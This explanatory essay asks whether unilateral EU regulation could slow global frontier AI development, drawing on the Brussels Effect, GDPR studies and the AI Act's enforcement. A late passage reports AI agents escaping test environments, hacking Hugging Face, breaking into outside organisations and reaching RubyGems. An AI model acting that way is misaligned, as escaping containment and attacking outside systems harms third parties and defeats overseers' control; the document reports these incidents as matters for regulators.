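# Can one region's regulation change the global pace of AI development? The evidence from past cases

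## What it would mean for one region to change the global pace of AI

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Most of these companies are American and their main rivals are Chinese, so almost every other government has to decide what it can do about a technology developed elsewhere. One option is a unilateral move, meaning a rule, ban or export restriction that a single jurisdiction adopts without waiting for others to agree. Governments have made such moves with many earlier technologies, from encryption software to genetically modified crops. People disagree about whether a unilateral move, particularly by the European Union or one of its members, could change the global pace of AI, which is how fast the world's most capable systems improve.

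The dispute became practical on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay urging rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and seek an antitrust exemption in Washington so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" in her annual address to the European Parliament. She said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts" (The News International,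 *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She argued that if the people who build the technology think it is time to slow down on models that improve themselves, public authorities should think so too.

Members of the Parliament had mixed reactions to this. Sceptics among them pointed out that most of the leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). Donald Trump had shown little interest in the executives' warnings, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) presented the speech as a stand against him. Specialists interviewed for *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) had other complaints. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate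 lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its own digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness about the risks but thought she gave no credible answer about what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under human control.

Uuk's complaint comes closest to the problem. Von der Leyen's offer was not a unilateral move, because she proposed a meeting, without a date or a guest list, to support something the companies might do anyway. The EU had also made no unilateral move aimed at pace by late November. At that point, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, using the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, which also binds foreign providers. It was also seeking a global pact through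 the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. What Europe could achieve alone, if it tried, is still an open question.

### Four outcomes

People who talk about Europe "slowing AI" may mean any of four things: slower progress at the frontier, slower adoption in one region, a change in the direction of development, or a change in who leads. A policy can produce one of these without the others, but people arguing about European regulation often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

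Amodei's essay was about frontier progress. If the leading laboratories take longer to build the next generation of models, everyone gets those models later, regardless of local law.

A region can slow its own adoption of AI without slowing development elsewhere. *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026 by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, describes a Europe in which data-protection rules bar most civil servants from using frontier systems. Such a ban changes how a ministry in Brussels or Berlin works, but a laboratory in California keeps the same chips and staff and loses only the ministry's business. Unless that lost revenue is large enough to affect what the laboratory can build, frontier development continues at the same pace and the region uses less of the technology. The scenario also illustrates how this can harm the region. In its imagined 2027, a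 wave of ransomware locks public bodies that have switched to weaker European models out of their own systems.

A change of direction means that developers build safer or simply different products, whether or not their pace changes. Much of the Commission's work falls into this category. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. Von der Leyen also promised joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers. A company can meet such demands by hiring more testers while keeping to its schedule. A safety rule also slows development if a developer must finish a long evaluation before releasing a model or using it to build the next one, but a claim that this has happened needs evidence beyond the existence of the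 rule.

A region's rank in AI is also distinct from the global pace of development. When the EU's leaders held their first AI summit, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, they discussed how to catch up with the United States and China. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described an agenda that put competitiveness first. Two weeks later, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to close the gap, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Closing it would not slow global development, and a third strong competitor would, if anything, push the other two to go faster. A region that restrains only its own developers drops in the ranking and may leave the frontier where it was.

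The usual American objection to a slowdown, that it would give China an advantage, is also about ranking. That objection could be correct and a slowdown could still work, since an American pause might both delay frontier advances and shrink the American lead. Von der Leyen gave ranking less weight, telling the Parliament that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface replied that this is true only up to a point, because expertise at the frontier compounds, and a region without enough of it eventually loses the ability to evaluate the systems it wants to govern.

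### Measuring the pace

There is no speedometer for AI, and the three usual measures can disagree.

One measure of the pace of AI is the growth of training compute. Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Analysts estimate how many arithmetic operations went into the largest training runs and by what factor that number rises each year. A chip shortage would affect this measure more directly than any other. Its weakness is that it counts an input, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *Europe 2031* rejects the conclusion many Europeans drew in early 2025 from R1, a cheaply trained model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that compute hardly mattered any more. It argues that efficiency and compute multiply each other, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so finds efficiency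 gains sooner.

Capability indices measure the pace of AI by what models can do. An index combines the results of many tests into a single scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can be compared even if they were never given the same tests. The pace is how fast the best score rises over time. But a point on the scale has no fixed meaning outside it, and a test that every good model passes can no longer distinguish between them.

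Release dates are the easiest measure of pace to observe, but they are easily misread because a law can delay a launch in one region, or everywhere, while research inside the company continues. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release in 2026, so anyone who judged progress by publicly available models would have missed it. For the same reason, a late European launch is evidence about adoption but very weak evidence about the pace of frontier development.

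All three measures also need a comparison with what would have happened without the new rule. Training runs may grow more slowly after a rule takes effect because of the rule, or because of a shortage of electricity or money. Since there is only one world to observe, an effect has to be fairly large before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary variation in the trend.

### Europe's position in figures

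*Europe 2031* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5%, against 80% for the United States. The scenario was written to press for more investment, so these figures are best treated as rough estimates, but the gap would still be large even if they were well off. It is unlikely to close soon. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and expects the expansion to cost €200 billion by 2036, most of it private money. Daan Juijn, one of the scenario's authors, told Science|Business (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*) that the large American cloud companies were spending that much in a single quarter of 2026. The EU's plan for seven "gigafactories", large data centres with advanced processors, had stalled by November because member states were quarrelling over the next EU budget.

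The position is similar for models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the count probably overstates Europe's position at the frontier. Europe's leading model developer is the French company Mistral. Juijn advises Europe to assume by default that it has lost the competition in large language models.

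The European Union seems to have more influence as a buyer. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) puts the single market at 450 million people, about one in eighteen of the world's population. They are rich by world standards, and the Union produces roughly a sixth of world output. Neither figure measures the Union's share of spending on AI, which may be lower if Europeans adopt AI more slowly. Market size may also overstate the Union's influence. Juijn expects compute to become very scarce, and if it does, a company that can sell all its capacity elsewhere would lose little by leaving a market whose rules it dislikes.

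Chipmaking equipment is the exception. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of leading-edge chips. Europe has perhaps a twentieth of the compute, a handful of the models, and a sizeable minority of the customers, but it is the sole supplier of a machine that other regions need. Different kinds of European action would therefore probably have different effects.

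### A rough accounting

To compare moves as different as a privacy law and an export ban, it helps to break their effect into parts. The following formula is a bookkeeping device made for that purpose, and has no standing as a model in the research literature:

**global slowdown = reach × bite × (1 − displacement)**

Reach is the share of the world's frontier work that the move covers. Bite is how much the move slows that work, from zero (no effect) to one (a complete halt). Displacement is the fraction of the lost work that people elsewhere make up.

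If a region with 5% of the world's compute halted all AI development, its reach would be 0.05 and its bite would be 1, assuming that compute is a fair stand-in for frontier work. Suppose half of the lost work reappeared abroad, because researchers emigrated and other customers bought the chips that the region would have bought. The global slowdown would then be 0.05 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If progress is proportional to work, the world would need about nine extra days to make what would have been a year's progress, a delay too small for any of the measures above to detect.

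Because compute grows exponentially, a one-off loss of it causes a fixed delay. If training compute multiplies by *g* each year and a move permanently removes a fraction *s* of it, the delay in years is −ln(1 − *s*) / ln *g*. With fourfold annual growth, chosen here for illustration, losing 2.5% of compute causes a delay of about a week, and losing half causes a delay of six months. Small moves therefore have little effect, and even a very large one causes only a limited delay unless it also lowers the rate of growth.

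Even 2.5% probably overstates the effect of the halt in the example. The global pace is by definition the pace of the best systems, which the leading laboratories build. If those laboratories train their models in the United States and rely on nothing in the region that stops, the halt removes 5% of the world's compute without delaying the frontier. The 5% also includes chips that run existing models for users, which is not frontier work. But a region with little compute and one indispensable research group or supplier would have a much larger effect than its share of chips suggests. The change in the global pace depends on how much of the leaders' work a move affects, and a region's share of compute is only a first guess at that.

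This is why a mild rule can in principle do more than a total ban. Suppose a condition for selling into Europe applied to companies responsible for 90% of the world's frontier work and slowed each of them by 3%, with no displacement. Global frontier work would slow by 2.7%, slightly more than if Europe closed down its entire industry. Only evidence from actual cases can settle whether any real rule reaches that much of the industry, or slows research as opposed to products.

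Displacement can also be greater than one or less than zero. If rivals respond to a region's restraint by racing harder, they may more than replace the lost work, which puts displacement above one and speeds AI up. Displacement is negative if others follow the region's example. In the case of the 5% halt, if foreign governments cut the same amount of work, displacement would be −1 and the global slowdown would be 10%.

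A unilateral move could affect other regions in several ways, through different parts of the formula. A large market extends a region's reach when foreign firms apply its rules to everything they make or foreign states copy them, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Gains or losses in demand affect bite by changing how much money developers have to spend. Even a small country can have both reach and bite if it withholds a scarce input and controls a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that buyers cannot avoid or soon replace. If other regions join a first step, displacement becomes negative. Three responses can counter these effects. Buyers can find another source or method (substitution), developers can relocate work to places without the rule, and governments that object to the move can retaliate, which can make the region withdraw it before it has had any effect.

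## How access to a large market carries rules abroad: the GDPR

A region that builds few frontier models can still have wide influence if the companies that build them must follow its rules to sell there. California had this kind of influence over cars. It limited exhaust emissions more strictly than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers designed vehicles to meet its limits because so many Americans bought their cars there. Other states, and eventually Congress, moved their limits towards California's. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described this pattern as the California effect. A manufacturer that has to meet a strict standard in one big market often saves money by building everything to that standard, so buyers elsewhere get the stricter product even if their governments don't require it.

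### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea of the California effect to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Earlier writers had explained the effect mainly by market size and economies of scale. Bradford thought this explanation was incomplete, because the United States, China and Japan also have large markets but in most fields do not set rules for the world. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) argues that markets spread a rule only if five conditions all hold.

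A jurisdiction needs a large market for its rules to spread abroad, but its influence on a firm depends on how much the firm sells there compared with everywhere else. An EU directive on scrapped cars, for example, covers recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which have a strong presence in Europe, adapted to it, while American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars there, hardly reacted. When Bradford wrote, the EU had 500 million consumers and, by Bradford's count, a quarter of the world's output. Both figures have since fallen, partly because Britain left, so the EU meets the market-size condition somewhat less strongly than it did.

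The jurisdiction also needs the political will to adopt strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, meaning officials who understand the industry and have the power to fine firms or shut them out of the market. Firms tend to follow the strictest rule, because a product that satisfies it usually satisfies the looser ones as well. Until the 1980s, the United States had stricter consumer and environmental protections than Europe, and European firms adjusted to American standards. Bradford attributes the EU's later shift to stricter rules partly to the precautionary principle, which lets EU regulators act before anyone has quantified a risk. American agencies generally have to show first that the risk is unreasonable.

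The target of the rule must be inelastic, which in Bradford's usage means that it cannot move away to escape the rule. Consumers rarely move abroad because of a product standard, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to comply. Capital moves much more easily. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could move their business to other financial centres, and the tax would not spread abroad and might not work even in the EU.

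When these four conditions hold, the EU can regulate what foreign firms do in Europe. Its rules spread beyond Europe only if a firm's product or conduct is non-divisible, so that it makes sense to treat all markets alike. Bradford (2021), interviewed in *The European Union in a globalised world*, distinguished legal, technical and economic reasons for this. Two global companies cannot legally merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so a European veto stops the merger everywhere. A firm may also find it technically hard to separate its European users' data from the rest, which is how Bradford explains the spread of privacy rules. Sometimes a firm could make two versions, but the second would cost more than it earns.

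When a firm chooses on these grounds to follow the EU rule worldwide, the Brussels Effect is de facto. It can become de jure when the firm, having already paid to comply, lobbies its own government to impose the same rule on domestic competitors that do not export and have paid nothing. Bradford notes that this step often does not happen. Foreign governments also copy EU law for reasons that have little to do with lobbying. EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, which makes them convenient for a ministry with few specialists.

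### When a developer would sell one version worldwide

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the theory to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. They kept most of Bradford's scheme but changed two parts. For elasticity, they considered both whether customers can move and how far demand would fall if compliance made an AI product more expensive or less useful. A large fall would shrink the European market and make developers more willing to leave it. They also treated non-divisibility as a matter of degree. A software company can nearly always make two versions at some cost. The cost is high when the versions diverge early in development ("early forking"), because the company must then maintain two sets of technology in parallel.

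Their reasoning implies a simple test. Suppose a developer can leave Europe, sell a separate European version, or sell one compliant version everywhere. Counting lost sales and lost time as costs, it will choose the single worldwide version only if both of these hold:

**extra cost of complying outside Europe < cost of keeping two versions**

**cost of complying in Europe + extra cost of complying outside Europe < European profit**

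A developer will apply a European rule worldwide only if the added cost of following it outside Europe is lower than both the cost of splitting its product and the European profit that remains after compliance in Europe. If splitting costs less, the developer is better off splitting. If the remaining profit is smaller, it would rather leave Europe than apply the rule everywhere. This test ignores reputation and assumes that the developer knows its costs. It implies that cheap rules spread easily, while expensive ones spread only when splitting is even more expensive and Europe is very profitable.

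Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to have a de facto effect. The proposal placed its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which they estimated made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Among these, they thought worldwide compliance particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some biometric products, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets tend to be regional. They expected the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread abroad. They also thought an effect possible for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. These were outside the high-risk category, but a developer might want everything built on its model to satisfy EU law by default.

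They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, particularly governments that trade heavily with the EU, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. Almost everything on their list is a product feature or part of the paperwork around a product. They came closest to predicting an effect on research when they suggested that EU definitions of "trustworthy" AI could shape what safety and fairness researchers work on. That would change the direction of research, but it would be little evidence of a change in its pace.

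### How far the GDPR travelled

In 2019 von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, called for a GDPR for AI. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. Organisations need a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data, and may collect only what they need. People can ask an organisation to show them, correct or delete the data it holds about them. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law applies to firms in the EU, wherever their users live, and to foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

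*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf of 157 countries with privacy laws by early 2022. The count is a poor measure of the GDPR's influence, though it is often used as one, because it includes the EU's own members and countries that legislated before the GDPR existed. Laws that resemble European practice may also descend from the EU's 1995 data-protection directive. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) gives a narrower and more informative list of places where the GDPR has served as a model, naming Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states.

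Even in those places, nobody has shown what legislators would have done without the GDPR. Public anger about data scandals was growing in many countries at the same time, and a parliament that wanted a privacy law anyway might have borrowed the GDPR's wording only to save work. Trading partners may also have felt commercial pressure to legislate, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank that opposes copying EU digital rules, calls this process a form of coercion. Bradford rejects the charge of imperialism and sees the EU's foreign influence as mostly a by-product of building the single market. They disagree more about motives than about facts, since Bradford accepts that foreign firms would often have preferred another rule.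 The GDPR seems to have shaped the content of many laws and probably brought some of them forward, but nobody knows how many would not exist without it.

Companies responded to the GDPR in three ways. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would offer the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. That spring, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from a contract with its Irish subsidiary to one with its American parent. The GDPR therefore no longer covered them, although the company promised similar privacy settings to everyone. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. Many firms also show American and European visitors the same privacy policy, which is cheaper than maintaining two, but a shared policy is weak evidence that a firm handles everyone's data in the same way.

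The actual behavior of websites is better evidence. When someone opens a page, the browser usually also contacts outside companies that supply advertisements, visitor statistics or videos. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) counted these contacts for more than 110,000 websites, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. They sorted the sites by location and audience, because the law does not apply when both the website and its visitors are outside the EU. Sites in that exempt group also reduced their contacts with outside companies, which supports the de facto Brussels Effect in the most direct test of it in the GDPR literature.

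The effect was limited, though. The number of contacts fell at once but then resumed its decades-long rise. Outside companies also set fewer cookies, the small files that identify returning visitors, and that drop lasted. The reason for the spillover is also unclear. Firms outside the EU did not know exactly when the law applied to them, and Peukert and colleagues note that the courts would need years to settle the question. Some firms may have complied out of caution and might have stopped once their lawyers were sure they were exempt.

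Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more outside suppliers than websites with a large share or with none, which fits this explanation. They suspect the reason is the design of the fine, because a site with a few European readers earns little from them but risks 4% of its worldwide turnover. A regulator can apparently increase its reach by setting penalties according to a company's total size.

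### What it did to innovation

Studies of the GDPR's economic effects mostly find that it imposed costs, but they differ much more on how large the costs were and whether they fell on Europe or on the world.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, quarter by quarter, from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter before the GDPR took effect in the second quarter of 2018. In that quarter 600,000 left, and by the end of the year the number of available apps had dropped by about a third. The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%.

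The apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3%. Janßen and colleagues worried more about the apps that never appeared. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. The law therefore seems to have deterred future successes along with failures, as would happen if developers facing higher costs couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from the app market in the long run, based on a model of how readily users substitute one app for another. The estimate leaves out any value people place on privacy.

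The GDPR's effect on apps appeared to be global. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7% and 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Apps that disappeared from the German version of the store had also disappeared from the versions for non-EU countries. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the GDPR had effects far outside its territory and that no unaffected region was available to compare with Europe.

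If apps disappeared at similar rates everywhere, the cause may have been a change to the whole store rather than the GDPR. Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at Oxford, argue in *Response* that Google caused the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical version, and in 2018 it carried out what they describe as the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable fall. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of the apps.

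This is a serious objection to the figures on departures but a weaker one to the figures on new apps. Janßen and colleagues also had data from Apple's store, where the number of new apps had likewise halved by late 2018, and Google's cleaning cannot explain that. The decline in new apps began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as developers anticipating the law, but a maturing market could produce the same pattern. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The GDPR very likely reduced the supply of apps, but by less than a third, and the worldwide part of the effect is the least certain.

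Almost everyone who studies the GDPR has trouble measuring its effects because the law has spread abroad. Researchers measure a law's effects by comparing people it affected with people it did not, and the further the law spreads, the fewer unaffected people remain. A comparison between Europe and America will therefore miss any effect the two share, and it could show no effect even if the Brussels Effect is strong.

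The comparison can also err in the other direction, by overstating the global loss. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture investment in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after May 2018. European start-ups made fewer deals and raised less money, particularly if they were young or worked with data. The trade publication AdExchanger put the relative fall in investment at 36%. But if an investor drops a start-up in Berlin and backs one in Boston instead, the gap between Europe and America widens by two deals although the world has lost none. IAPP's *Academic report*, a summary by the privacy profession's association, mentions a slight rise in the number of deals elsewhere, which is consistent with such displacement but doesn't prove it. It also reports that investment in European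 start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50%.

In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined which investors had withdrawn. Using data on deals from 2014 to 2019, they found that the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in the United States. The fall for European investors was 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join a deal as a junior partner to a European investor who knew the local rules. Two of the four authors acknowledge support from the research group Data Catalyst. The fall in investment was a loss for Europe, but it is ambiguous evidence about innovation worldwide, because American investors kept their money and could invest it at home.

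Websites' use of outside suppliers fell after the GDPR took effect but recovered quickly. Johnson and colleagues visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market was 17% higher because websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where supplier use was still 6% lower. Supplier use had been growing for years, so a return to the old level may hide some lasting loss.

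The sample included websites from all over the world, but the researchers appeared as French visitors, so their results describe how those sites treated Europeans. Peukert and colleagues used data collected as if by an American visitor and found a similar rise in Google's market share. The GDPR's effect on market leadership therefore seems to have reached the United States, at least for a time. Weak enforcement may explain why much of the regulation's other impact faded. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry over these practices until the end of 2020, and until then firms set their own standards of compliance. A jurisdiction can therefore have the regulatory capacity Bradford describes on paper without using it.

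Demirer and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using records from a large cloud-computing provider. They compared firms that operated only in the EU with firms that operated only in the United States, about 37,000 in all, matching them by industry and earlier cloud use. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than their American counterparts and used 15% less computing. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the law had made data 22% more expensive to use. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, total production costs rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. The study left out multinationals, so it measured only an effect within Europe and cannot show whether global companies changed their behaviour elsewhere.

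### From products to research

Even under assumptions that favor a large effect, a 15% fall in European computing would delay the growth of world AI compute by only about two days. If Europe's entire 5% share of that compute shrank by 15% and nobody else used the chips, the world would lose about 0.8% of its compute. The two-day delay follows from the illustrative rate used earlier, fourfold growth per year. The firms in the study were also ordinary businesses running ordinary software before 2020. Costs rose less for larger firms and for those that relied more on computing than on data. Frontier developers are exceptionally large and rely exceptionally heavily on computing, although they also use enormous amounts of text and images, some of it personal.

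The more important limitation is that a frontier laboratory can make the kinds of changes the GDPR required to the service it offers users, without changing how it trains its models. It can ask Europeans for consent, let them download or delete their conversations, keep records for regulators and switch off a feature in Germany. It can do the same for customers in Brazil and Japan, because one system is easier to run than two. Work on the next model continues as before. The rule would then cover practically the whole frontier industry, so its reach would be close to one, but its bite on research and the resulting global slowdown would both be close to zero.

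Rules of this kind may still take up some of a laboratory's engineering time and reduce its revenue, but nothing in the GDPR studies suggests that these losses add up to a measurable delay.

A rule would affect research more directly if it governed something a developer fixes during training, such as which data goes into the model or which tests the model must pass before training continues. A separate European version would then be expensive because it might need its own training run, so the developer would have a strong reason to follow one rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's early forking, in which versions split early in development, would work in the regulator's favour here. The GDPR itself might have this effect through personal data in training sets, since a model cannot easily be divided into European and non-European parts.

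But a rule that slowed training would also impose a much larger cost outside Europe. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its profit in Europe, and following the rule worldwide would delay its next model by three months. If the delay would lose it more than a fifth of its profit to rivals, the developer would do better to leave Europe or offer Europeans an older model. The more closely companies compete, the more profit they lose from a delay, and the shorter the delay they would accept to keep full access to the European market. A fine on worldwide turnover makes it more expensive to break the rule while staying in Europe, but a company that leaves can avoid future fines.

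The GDPR could bind foreign firms because the users it protected stayed in Europe, but AI researchers and training runs can move elsewhere. If the EU regulated research only where it took place, the research could leave, as Bradford expects of mobile targets. To reach research done elsewhere, the EU would have to make the way a model was trained a condition of selling it to Europeans. It would also have to persuade companies that those sales were worth the delay. Even the GDPR's modest demands led two large American newspapers to turn away European readers.

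## The EU AI Act and what it has changed outside Europe

The AI Act partly makes a model's sale in Europe depend on how the model was trained. Most of the law covers AI systems with a particular use, such as software for screening job applicants. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. This chapter applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, meaning that they first make it available there, free or for money. American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore have duties under the Act.

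### What a foreign developer has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the largest ones. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes systemic risk, though the Commission can change this threshold without a new law. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach it in 29 days. The research group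 Epoch AI has counted 12 developers that have probably crossed the threshold, seven of them American and one European, according to Nagrath's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026).

Article 55 of the Act lists the extra duties. As Constantin (2026) summarises them in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, a developer must test its model with documented attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The systemic risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control.

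The law doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies can sign it to show how they intend to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the law, but it can expect more requests for information than the signatories get.

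One commitment in the code comes closer to a brake on development than anything in the Act. Signatories promise to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and to continue developing or releasing a model only if it stays within that limit, though each company sets its own.

Christoph describes how the AI Office can escalate, starting with a demand for documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum fine would be more than €9 billion.

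### Timetable and enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In the summer of 2026 the EU also amended the Act through a law known as the AI omnibus. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change Article 55, so the EU kept to its schedule for frontier models. The high-risk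 rules it delayed were the ones that Siegmann and Anderljung had mainly expected to spread abroad.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests covered security, access for outside testers, and monitoring after release.

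By then the Commission had more urgent problems. That summer an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and reminded them that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

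Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

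No fine or order to restrict a model had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases against large online platforms under the Digital Services Act also brought no fines in their first year. Staffing is a more lasting problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

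### A condition of sale with no cap on training

The Act does not limit how much compute a developer may use. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations only determines which models carry extra duties, and a model trained with a hundred times as much compute has the same legal duties as one just above the threshold. Even a recall applies only to the European market, so the developer could go on selling the model in America and using it to build the next one.

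The Act's requirements are less clear while a model is still in development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But the Commission told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models run from the start of the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the model's retirement. These positions are hard to reconcile for a model that never goes on sale in Europe, but they are compatible for one that eventually does, because its developer can be required to show that it managed the risks during training.

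Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Some argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale. Benifei believes the AI Office has the powers it needs. The Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, but its final guidance contained no significant explanation, as the law firm Orrick noted in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

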